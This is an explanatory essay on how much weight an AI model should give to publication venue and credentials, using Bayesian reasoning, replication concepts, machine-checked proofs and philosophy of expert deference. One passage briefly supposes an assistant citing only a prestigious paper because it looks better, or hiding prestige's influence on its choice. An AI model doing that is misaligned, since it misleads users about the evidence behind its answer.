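# Source trust and credentialism in AI judgments: how much weight should publication venue carry?

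## What source trust, credentials and calibration mean

Source trust is how much one raises or lowers the probability that a claim is true because a particular source asserts it. Everyone depends on it, since nobody can check more than a small fraction of what they read. AI systems depend on it too. A chatbot that draws its answers from journals, preprints, news sites and forums relies on some of them more than others, whether or not its developers planned how. Credentialism is the mistake of giving a source's status more weight than its track record warrants, or of letting status stand in for evidence one could check. In research, the most visible mark of status is the venue, meaning the journal, conference or server where a work appeared.

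In a hypothetical case, a user asks an AI assistant whether a phone app that reminds patients to take their blood-pressure pills gets them to take more pills. The assistant finds two randomized trials. One appeared in a famous medical journal and reports a clear improvement. The other reports no improvement and is a preprint, a full manuscript that its authors posted publicly before, or without, review by a journal. The user asks which is right. The assistant has read only the abstracts so far. If it opens the full papers, it will find that the journal trial had 80 patients and the preprint trial had 1,200, and that the preprint's authors posted their data and code.

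Before the assistant opens the papers, the venue is one of the few things it can judge them by. After reading them, it also has their sample sizes, methods and data, so the journal's name should matter less, though perhaps still a little.

### How a language model meets its sources

A language model, the kind of AI system behind such assistants, first learns by predicting an enormous amount of text. That text mixes claims with reputations, and the model learns which journals people call prestigious long before anything teaches it which journals turn out to be right. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested shifted their answers more with a news outlet's popularity than with its reliability. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that training may have made popularity a proxy for trustworthiness.

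Many assistants also fetch documents when a question comes in and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This is how the two trials reach the assistant. Retrieval gives the model something concrete to answer from, but the documents can conflict with what the model learned in training and with each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, list ambiguous names, outdated documents and false information among the causes of conflicts between documents. As *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out, even a system that cites flawlessly needs trustworthy documents to cite. Its operator can restrict it to a curated collection, which cannot cover every question, or let it search the open web, which covers nearly everything but varies in quality.

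Finally, developers train the model further to behave as they want, which shapes when it hedges, cites sources or sides with an official body. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies.

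### What a reader can infer from a venue's name

Journals publish research articles that their editors select. In some fields, especially computer science, conferences also select and publish papers, and a paper at a leading conference counts as much as one in a leading journal. Both normally rely on peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before the editors or organisers decide whether to accept it.

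PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* page describes a typical version of peer review. An editor picks reviewers for their expertise in the subject. By default, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. Each reviewer aims to report within ten days on questions such as whether the data and analyses support the claims, and whether the methods section has enough detail for someone else to repeat the experiment. The editor then decides, and can go against the majority of the reviewers. The guidelines do not call for reviewers to repeat the experiment themselves. Peer review is mostly an expert reading of a manuscript, so it can catch a bad analysis much more easily than bad data.

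Acceptance can mean quite different things at different journals:

- **Soundness.** PLOS ONE asks whether a paper is technically rigorous and whether the data support its conclusions. PeerJ's *Editorial Criteria* likewise tell reviewers to judge soundness and leave importance aside.
- **Novelty.** PLOS ONE requires that the results have not appeared elsewhere. This is a low bar, and many journals want something more surprising.
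- **Importance.** Many journals, as PLOS ONE notes, also use review to decide whether an article is important enough for them. The more famous the journal, the more of its fame probably comes from this filter.

Publication in any venue doesn't guarantee that a paper's claims are true. In the pill-reminder case, the famous journal's name is decent evidence that experts read the trial and that an editor found it interesting, but the editor's interest has no obvious bearing on whether the app works.

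Preprint servers promise much less. On arXiv, a large server for physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields, volunteer experts check that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest researchers, according to the server's *Volunteer Moderators* page. These checks are quick, and a moderator who sees no problem does nothing. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, requires papers to be scholarly and at least minimally informative but does not peer review them, according to its *Moderation Policy*. But The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section, flooded with AI-generated review articles, now relies on outside peer review to filter review and position papers. A preprint can also appear in a famous journal a year later with barely any change to its evidence.

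People often measure venue prestige by the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the official formula:

$$\text{impact factor}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

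In one of the guide's worked examples, 4,806 citations divided by 1,015 articles and reviews gives an impact factor of 4.7. The numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, but the denominator excludes the editorials and letters themselves, so the figure only approximates a mean, as Clarivate's *Journal Impact Factor (JIF)* page acknowledges.

Even an exact mean would be a poor guide to any one paper. If nine of a journal's ten articles collect one citation each and the tenth collects 91, the journal's impact factor is 10, though no article has close to 10 citations. Citations also track attention, and researchers cite even papers they think are wrong. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help choose which journals to add to a citation index. Attention is a sensible thing to count for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether an app helps people take their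 pills.

### The definitions, more exactly

Source trust applies to a particular source making a particular claim. It also depends on what the reader already knows, because a journal's name can change a reader's confidence in a claim a lot before they read the paper and hardly at all afterwards. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the source is to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false.

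Source credibility is distinct from the credibility of the message itself. Schuster and colleagues separate the two by attributing equally plausible statements to invented newspapers, agencies and people, so that only the source can affect the answer. They also borrow a distinction between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties say about it. A journal's prestige combines both. Neither is a track record, which counts how often the source's past claims proved correct.

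A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability should prove true. If half of all claims in a collection are true, a system that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones. Researchers therefore also use measures, such as the Brier score, that reward making this distinction.

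Good overall calibration can also hide bad source trust. Suppose an assistant gives 80% confidence to each of 200 claims, 100 from famous journals and 100 from preprints, and 160 prove true, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. If 65 of the journal claims and 95 of the preprint claims are true (invented numbers), the assistant overrates the journals and underrates the preprints, and the two errors cancel. Source trust is calibrated only if confidence matches accuracy within each kind of source.

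Credentialism, then, is relying too much on credentials. Relying on a source with a good record is ordinary inference, and often the only option. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a model of human reading in which people fall back on the source when they can't judge the content themselves. Anthropic similarly says that people can reasonably rely on sources such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia without verifying what they are told, provided the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability.

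If the famous journal's trials have held up more often than comparable preprints, an assistant with only two abstracts should favour the journal. That preference becomes credentialism if it is stronger than the record supports, if the assistant could open both papers and doesn't, or if it opens them and still lets the journal's name outweigh a trial fifteen times the size that it has no reason to doubt.

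The opposite error is to ignore credentials that carry information. An assistant that trusts a well-run journal, a preprint and an anonymous forum post equally discards evidence. It is also easy to manipulate, since anyone can write a forum post.

Researchers have built tests with conflicting standards for how a model should treat sources. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, hold each paper's title and abstract fixed, change the venue, citation counts and author details, and count any resulting change in a model's recommendation as bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues take as an axiom that a model should move further towards a claim when a more reliable source makes it, and they count indifference to the source as a failure. A model that ignored sources would look unbiased on the first test (random variation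 aside) and score at chance on the second.

Both tests are defensible. Jinadu and colleagues study requests for the paper that best addresses a query, in which the user didn't ask for prestige, and they exempt users who explicitly want highly cited work. Ashkinaze and colleagues study factual questions and use measured reliability instead of fame. So a changed answer by itself shows only that status made a difference, and calling that difference credentialism requires knowing how much weight the status deserved.

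### Two cases that test the definitions

If a celebrated physicist writes a paper on the causes of a financial crisis, trusting it as much as the physicist's work on superconductors is credentialism, because the credentials, though real, are in physics. Giving the authorship no weight might also be a mistake, since some habits, such as care with statistics, probably carry over. How much carries over is an empirical question with little data behind it. Ashkinaze and colleagues observe that a website about drugs deserves more trust on drugs than on films, and that nobody has reliability scores for sources broken down by subject at scale. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) studies the problem experimentally by giving language models a fictional informant's accuracy record and then varying the domain of the claim they must judge.

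In the other case, an unknown student posts a proof of a hard theorem, written so that a proof-checking program can verify every step. Until someone runs the program, the student's obscurity is some evidence against the proof, because unknown authors' proofs of hard theorems probably fail more often than specialists' proofs. Once the program accepts the proof, its verdict screens off the author's name, meaning that the name gives no further information about whether the proof is valid. The formal statement may still not match the theorem as the student describes it, but readers can check that by reading the statement. Marking the proof down at this point because its author has no university post is pure credentialism.

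Readers can check most empirical papers only in part. The assistant can read the preprint trial's methods and rerun its analysis, but it cannot watch the researchers count pills. A venue's or author's record of honest, careful work gives some information about the parts no reader can inspect.

### Reading, believing and telling

Prestige can affect what an assistant reads or cites, what it believes, and what it tells the user, and the right amount of influence differs between them. ("Believes" is shorthand here for the probability that the system assigns to a claim.)

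When time is limited, it may be sensible to start with the famous journal. A user who wants the papers that everyone in a field discusses is asking about prestige, so an assistant can use citation counts to find them. But a choice about what to read can become a choice about what to believe. If the assistant never opens the preprint, it settles the pill-reminder question without weighing the larger trial. Authors can be harmed too. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that when people treat journal rankings as markers of credibility, scholars shut out of prestigious venues for reasons other than merit can lose their own credibility.

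Prestige should affect belief only as evidence about truth. An assistant can fail in two ways, which Ashkinaze and colleagues measure separately. It can misjudge how reliable a source is, or it can judge the source correctly but not use that judgment when it revises its answer. Better information about journals would fix only the first failure.

Deciding what to tell the user is partly a matter of honesty. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information that the user would want. In the pill-reminder case, a good answer would say that the trials conflict, which way the evidence leans and how strongly, and whether it leans that way because of the trials' size or the journal's name. An assistant can reach the right belief and still mislead the user, for example by citing only the famous paper because it looks better in an answer. It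 can also leave prestige out of its explanation when prestige still affects its choice. When Jinadu and colleagues instructed models to disregard authority, mentions of authority fell much faster than its effect on the recommendations.

### Replication, reproduction and truth

A track record needs some test of whether past claims held up, and researchers have used the names of these tests loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) admits that the organisation's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. It now uses these definitions:

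- Reproduction investigates the same question with the same data and the same analysis.
- A robustness check keeps the data and tries other justifiable analyses.
- Replication investigates the same question with independent data.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same main distinction, between rerunning the original code on the original data and obtaining new data. In the pill-reminder case, an assistant that downloads the preprint's files and gets the same numbers has reproduced the result. A third team that recruits new patients and tests the same app is attempting a replication.

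Neither reproducing nor replicating a result proves that it is true. A reproduction repeats any errors in the data, so if patients overstated how many pills they took, the same code will return the same inflated figure. A replication can have the same flaw if the new team also relies on patients' own reports. A failed replication doesn't show that the original was false, either. The National Academies stress that results can fail to replicate without any error, for example because of an unknown source of variation. The app might help forgetful patients but not those who skip pills because of side effects, in which case both trials could be right about the people they studied.

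The Center for Open Science warns that a successful reproduction does not imply a successful replication, and that even "credible" does not mean "true". SCORE, its large programme on the social and behavioural sciences, reports reproducibility, robustness and replicability in three separate papers. A statement that a journal's findings "hold up" therefore means little unless we know which of these tests they passed. For a single disputed claim, the National Academies recommend looking beyond individual replications to reviews of all the evidence on the subject, so an assistant that finds two conflicting trials has good reason to look for a third.

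## How much a source's name should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, fixes how far a source's word should move a reader. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a report changes the odds like this:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{source asserts the claim} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{source asserts the claim} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

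The likelihood ratio is the probability that a source would publish a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would publish it if it were false. If a news site has a 60% chance of publishing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the ratio is 3. A reader who thought the claim had a 20% chance of being true should then triple the odds from 0.25 to 0.75 when the site publishes it, which raises the probability to about 43%.

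If the site would run the claim with probability 0.6 whether it was true or false, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann call such a source a randomizer. Their "truth-teller" affirms every truth and no falsehood, so its word would make any reader certain. A source that asserts falsehoods more readily than truths should lower a reader's confidence in what it asserts.

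A source can be right most of the time and still deserve no weight. Someone in a desert who forecasts a dry day every morning may be right 95% of the time, but they would have made the same forecast before a storm, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A journal whose findings are true only half the time is quite informative if just 10% of the hypotheses behind its submissions are true, because acceptance raises the odds that a hypothesis is true from 1:9 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. To judge how much weight a source deserves, a reader therefore needs to know both how often its claims are true and how likely they were to be true beforehand.

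A preprint server that accepts nearly every paper in its subject area would post a paper whether or not its claim was true, so the server's name adds almost no evidence beyond the authors' own assertion.

### A better filter can produce a less reliable journal

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to positive findings, meaning statistically significant results. His formula for the share of these findings that are true uses three quantities: the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), the probability that a study detects an effect that exists (power), and the probability that it reports an effect that doesn't exist (the false-positive rate).

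$$\text{share true} = \frac{\text{prior} \times \text{power}}{\text{prior} \times \text{power} + (1 - \text{prior}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Ioannidis wrote the prior as odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that Ioannidis's formula reduces to the odds form above, where the likelihood ratio is power divided by the false-positive rate. A study with 80% power and the conventional 5% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 16.

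This example compares two invented journals, treating each journal's review and its authors' studies as a single filter. The selective journal favours surprising hypotheses, of which only 10% are true, but it has the better filter, with power of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The modest journal publishes tests of likelier hypotheses, of which 30% are true, and its filter has power of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the selective journal's filter passes 90 true ones and 18 false ones, so about 83% of its positive findings are true. The modest journal's filter passes 240 true ones and 35 false ones, so about 87% of its positive findings are true.

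A paper in the modest journal is slightly more reliable, even though the journal's filter is much worse (a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 45 for the selective journal). The two journals would be equally reliable if about 13% of the selective journal's hypotheses were true instead of 10%.

For any single claim, though, the ranking reverses. The table shows the probability that a positive finding is true for each combination of journal and kind of hypothesis.

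| | Surprising hypothesis (prior 10%) | Likelier hypothesis (prior 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective journal | 83% | 95% |
| Modest journal | 64% | 87% |

An assistant that can read the claim and has some idea how plausible it was beforehand should use the likelihood ratio, which favours the selective journal in both columns. It should use overall accuracy only if it knows nothing about a paper except where it appeared. If it mixes the two by starting from the selective journal's 83% and then marking a claim down for being surprising, it counts the surprise twice.

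Bias can easily weaken even this excellent filter. Ioannidis adds a bias term, *u*, for the proportion of analyses that shouldn't have produced a finding but that researchers still report as one, for example by switching outcomes after seeing the data. If *u* is 0.05 at the selective journal, its effective false-positive rate rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the share of its findings that are true drops from 83% to 59%. It seems plausible that a journal known to reward surprising results would attract more of this bias, though the formula can't show whether it does.

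Competition between research teams can also weaken the evidence a published result provides. Suppose ten teams test the same hypothesis, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and a reader learns only that at least one team found an effect. That outcome is nearly certain if the effect exists, but it has a 40% chance even if the effect doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, down from 16 for a single team's result. A journal can put readers in this position without being dishonest if it publishes the one striking result and nobody writes up the other nine.

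Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's model is partly circular, because it allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. When the bias term *u* is 0.05, for example, no study can have a likelihood ratio above 20, however large and careful it is. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same title, answered that the credibility of the original examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and that the equations work with any significance threshold. The objection seems strong against the claim that most findings are false, which depends on the values assumed for bias and priors, but much weaker against the formula, which is only Bayes' rule. The model also assumes that hypotheses are either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* re-examines.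 For example, the hypothesis that a pill-reminder app works doesn't fit easily into either category if the app gets patients to take only 1% more of their pills.

### When the argument makes the source irrelevant

So far the reader has had only the claim and the source. Once they can read the argument too, the source may have nothing left to add. In that case the argument screens off the source:

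$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, source}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

The equation means that truth and venue are conditionally independent: among papers with equally good arguments, those in famous venues are true no more often than the rest. "Argument" covers everything the reader can inspect, including methods and data. The equation holds if a venue's choices are connected to the truth only through things the reader has seen and judged correctly.

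Suppose that well-designed trials reach true conclusions 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, wherever they appear. Suppose also that 90% of trials in a famous journal are well designed, compared with 50% on a preprint server. A reader who knows only the venue should put the chance that a trial's conclusion is true at 76% for the journal and 60% for the preprint server. A reader who has established that both trials are well designed should put it at 80% for each, because the venue was only evidence about the design.

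The formula also shows how little a journal's name can matter in the pill-reminder case. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds that the app works. Also suppose the journal's 80-patient trial had a 30% chance of detecting a real improvement, the 1,200-patient preprint trial had a 95% chance, and both had a 5% false-positive rate. The small trial's positive result multiplies the odds by 6. The large trial's negative result divides them by 19, because such a result would occur 5% of the time if the app works and 95% if it doesn't. The assistant ends up with a probability of about 24% that the app works. To bring it back to even odds, the journal's name would need to add a likelihood ratio of more than 3, beyond everything the assistant has learned from the papers.

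Simple arithmetic is where screening off works best. Ioannidis's essay, which has thousands of citations, includes an example about the genetics of schizophrenia: 100,000 gene variants, about ten of them truly associated with the disease, and studies with 60% power. If ten teams run the study and one finds an association, the essay puts the probability that it is real at 1.5 in 10,000. The essay's own formula gives about 2.5 in 10,000. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and the thousands of citations have no bearing on which number is right. (The conclusion that the finding is almost certainly false survives either way.)

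Most empirical papers don't offer such an easy check, and screening off can fail in several ways.

One reason the venue can still matter after a careful reading is that the reader can't see everything relevant. A paper may not mention the analyses its authors tried and dropped, and a fabricated dataset can look exactly like a genuine one. Suppose that among trials that look well designed, 5% of those in a famous journal and 15% of those on a preprint server rest on bad data. Suppose also that trials with bad data reach true conclusions only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the rest. After a careful reading, the reader should then be 77% confident in the journal trial's conclusion and 71% confident in the preprint's. But the remaining difference could favour either venue, because peer review is poor at catching bad data and a forger has more to gain from a famous journal than from a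 preprint server.

A source's name can also matter because the reader may be unable to judge the argument. Suppose an assistant approves 70% of the sound proofs it reads and 30% of the unsound ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, so a specialist's word with a ratio of 10 is much better evidence. The specialist may also know of counterevidence that the paper omits. Philosophers disagree about how completely a novice should defer, but the novice clearly shouldn't act as if they had understood the proof.

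Screening off also fails when an assistant has read only the abstract, because authors choose what goes into it. This is the easiest failure to fix, because the assistant can open the paper.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is the extreme case of an argument that makes its source irrelevant. Mathematicians, and increasingly AI systems, write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every logical step. The kernel is so unlikely to accept an invalid proof that its approval outweighs almost any prior. If it accepted one in a million invalid proofs, a theorem that had looked 1,000 to 1 against would end up at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

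Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest test of a published literature so far. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was proved in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents in writing a complete proof in Lean. The agents found many errors in the published arguments, mostly minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

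The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Specialists' acceptance of the classification turned out to be good evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for the individual steps of its proof. This makes some sense, because a false theorem of such importance would probably have contradicted other results over the decades, while a faulty step in the proof of a true theorem need not have done so.

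A check can also answer objections that would otherwise depend on whom one trusts. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 175,187 machine-written files with no accompanying paper. A critic named Nielsen objected that one of the proof's internal conditions, supposedly geometric, was defined as "True". Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive, which took 52 hours of computing time. Schiller confirmed that the condition is trivial but rejected the conclusion that the proof fails, because a trivial intermediate step cannot invalidate a derivation that a sound checker accepts. The final statement is the standard one from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking this did not require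 knowing who Alpöge is or understanding the proof.

Even after Lean has checked a proof, the formal statement may not match the informal theorem, and the Lean Language Reference warns in *Validating a Lean Proof* that Lean can't check this. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the theorem is about positive whole numbers and Lean's natural numbers include zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). This kind of error does no lasting harm, since nobody can prove the false statement. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example using the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. If "there is a point at least as high as every other" becomes "for every point there is one at least as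 high", Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, but it is now trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched about 10,000 formal problems, some overlapping, from collections that researchers use to test AI provers. They found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. They also traced at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in Lean that let a proof pass without the ordinary kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the manual recommends stricter checking tools for unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

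Some statements are much harder to verify than others. A mathematician can read the Riemann hypothesis in Lean in a minute. The classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and according to the post, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

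The author's name can matter again when judging whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose a specialist would have given the unknown student's theorem a 10% chance of being true, and there is a 2% chance that the formal statement misses the intended meaning. After the proof passes the check, confidence in the theorem should be about 98%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the translation. Until someone reads the statement, a careful formalizer's record is evidence that the translation is accurate.

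The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. The mismatch matters to a reader who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its method, but not to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

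### Reports that change trust in their source

The likelihood ratio assumes that the reader knows how reliable the source is. Readers are usually unsure, so a report is evidence about the source as well as the claim. If a respected newspaper announces that a common food additive doubles lifespan, a sensible reader will take the claim more seriously than before but trust the newspaper somewhat less.

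Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of this double revision. In the first, which Bovens and Hartmann developed in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, and the reader is unsure which. Suppose the reader gives the claim 10% and gives the source an 80% chance of being reliable, and that a randomizer would assert the claim half the time. Out of 1,000 such cases:

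- The claim is true in 100. The source is reliable in 80 of these and asserts it every time. In the other 20 it asserts the claim 10 times by luck.
- The claim is false in 900. The source is reliable in 720 of these and never asserts it. In the other 180 it asserts the claim 90 times.

That makes 180 assertions, of which 90 are true and 80 come from a reliable source. So one report raises belief in the claim from 10% to 50% and lowers trust in the source from 80% to 44%.

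*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a general rule with the same structure, in which the new belief is an average of what the report would imply under each theory of the source, weighted by the revised trust in that theory. In this example, a reliable source would make the claim certain and a randomizer would leave it at 10%, so the new belief is 44% of 100% plus 56% of 10%, or about 50%.

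The second model, from the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows every degree of reliability, down to a source that systematically asserts falsehoods. It shows why a reader's trust should change less when a source has a long record. Suppose the source's record amounts to ten past reports, eight of them right, and it now asserts a claim that the reader thinks has a 10% chance of being true. Belief in the claim rises to 31%, and the source's expected accuracy falls from 80% to about 76%. With a hundred past reports, eighty of them right, belief in the claim still rises to 31%, but expected accuracy stays above 79%. A single odd paper should hardly reduce trust in a journal with a long, well-measured record, though it might reasonably destroy trust in a new website.

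This procedure is risky because the reader uses their own uncertain beliefs to grade the sources that ought to correct them. An assistant that is wrongly confident of a popular view will mark down each source that disagrees, then discount whatever that source reports next. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes simulations in which agents that revised their trust in this way could end up with less accurate beliefs than agents that kept it fixed. Merdes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to updating one report at a time, which ignores the link that each report creates between belief in the claim and trust in the source, so the order of the reports affects the result. They contrast this with grading sources by known outcomes, as one does with a pregnancy test. For journals, the nearest equivalent is a record of which findings later held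 up, which is expensive to build but doesn't depend on what the assistant already believes.

### Copied and correlated reports

A surprising report lowers trust in its source, but agreement from other sources can restore it. In the Bovens and Hartmann example, if a second source, equally trusted and fully independent, asserts the same claim, belief in the claim rises from 50% to 90% and trust in the first source rises from 44% to 80%. A third such source raises belief to about 99% and trust to 88%.

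All of this depends on the sources being independent. Bovens and Hartmann call sources independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't help us predict another's. Independent sources tend to agree, but only because they are responding to the same facts. If the second source copied the first, it would have made the same report whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 50%. If there is an even chance that it copied, belief should rise only to about 63%.

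The same arithmetic shows why independent replication is valuable. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended Ioannidis's model to show that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. A hypothesis with a 10% prior reaches 64% after one positive study with a likelihood ratio of 16, and 97% after a second independent one. But a preprint and its later journal version count as one study, as do a trial and the ten news stories that repeat its press release. An assistant that counted the preprint and the journal article separately would report 97% when it should report 64%, plus whatever the journal's review adds.

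Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of an intelligence agency that is convinced by several reports of weapons of mass destruction, then learns that all the sources shared a flawed approach. In the paper's experiments, people handled this kind of dependence fairly well. Participants lowered their trust in a source after one unlikely report and raised it as other sources agreed. They lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources had a common background, such as the same poor school.

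An assistant reading research papers often has to work out for itself what the papers have in common. If two trials of a pill-reminder app share the flaw of relying on patients' own reports, the second adds little to the evidence from the first, even if it has different authors and appears in a better journal.

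## Arguments for and against deferring to credentialed sources

The formulas for revising a belief require a figure for the source's reliability, which readers seldom have. Instead, they usually know the source's credentials, such as a degree, a university post or a journal's acceptance. Philosophers disagree about how far a reader should defer to people with credentials, that is, adopt a view wholly or partly because those people hold it. Most of the arguments are about experts rather than journals, and some are weaker when applied to journals.

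### Relying on people who know more

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave a much-discussed argument for deference, which goes roughly like this:

1. People believe far more than they could ever collect evidence for. Hardwig believed in relativity but doubted that any amount of study would let him follow the mathematics.
2. If a layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe it too.
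3. Experts have studied the question at length, so their views are less likely to be mistaken than a layperson's.
4. A layperson who recognises someone as an expert therefore can't rationally refuse to defer. They may raise objections, but the expert must judge whether the objections are any good.

Hardwig added to the second premise that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson hears of it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on each other but rejects this addition. Almassi seems to be right, because if an expert asserts truths more readily than falsehoods, the assertion is evidence for anyone who lacks the expert's data. The argument is also better without the addition, because deference can then come in degrees, as evidence does.

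Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layperson can refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, the layperson should follow the best of them if they can be ranked. Otherwise, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on nonrational grounds.

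In the pill-reminder case, both teams ran a trial, which is the kind of work that makes someone worth deferring to. The journal is a third party, and its acceptance of one team's paper suggests that the editors had reason to think that team had good reasons for its claims. Hardwig's argument shows that the assistant must trust somebody about what happened to the patients, but it gives little reason to trust the published team over the other one.

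### When thinking for oneself does worse

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways to approach a public controversy. Credulity means adopting the view most experts hold. Scepticism means suspending judgment immediately. Critical Thinking means assessing the arguments oneself and giving no weight to who endorses them. Huemer assumes that the experts are intelligent, well informed and have long studied the question, and that the reader has no exceptional cognitive advantages.

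Critical thinking is never the best strategy, whether the experts agree or not. If they agree, a critical thinker who reaches the same view has gained nothing, one who reaches a different view is probably wrong, and one who reaches no view has probably missed a truth. If they are divided, the question is probably too hard for the reader as well, and suspending judgment is safer.

One objection to deferring is that the reader could combine the experts' opinions with their own. Huemer compares the choice to one between two instruments, one 80% accurate and the other 60% accurate. If the reader uses both, their errors are independent, and both answers start out equally likely, the reader should be about 86% confident when the instruments agree. When they disagree, the reader should be about 73% confident in the better one's answer. The weaker instrument never changes which answer the reader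 should favor, but it makes their confidence more accurate.

Huemer grants that extra information should help an ideal Bayesian, but he argues that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, so the small gain isn't worth the risk. The case against combining one's own judgment with the experts' depends heavily on this claim about human psychology.

Huemer also poses a good puzzle for defenders of Critical Thinking. A conscientious student who has passed a critical thinking course studies a question in moral philosophy and announces the answer. Few professors would adopt it on the student's word. But if the student's methods aren't reliable enough for the professor to accept the answer, it is hard to see why the student should accept it.

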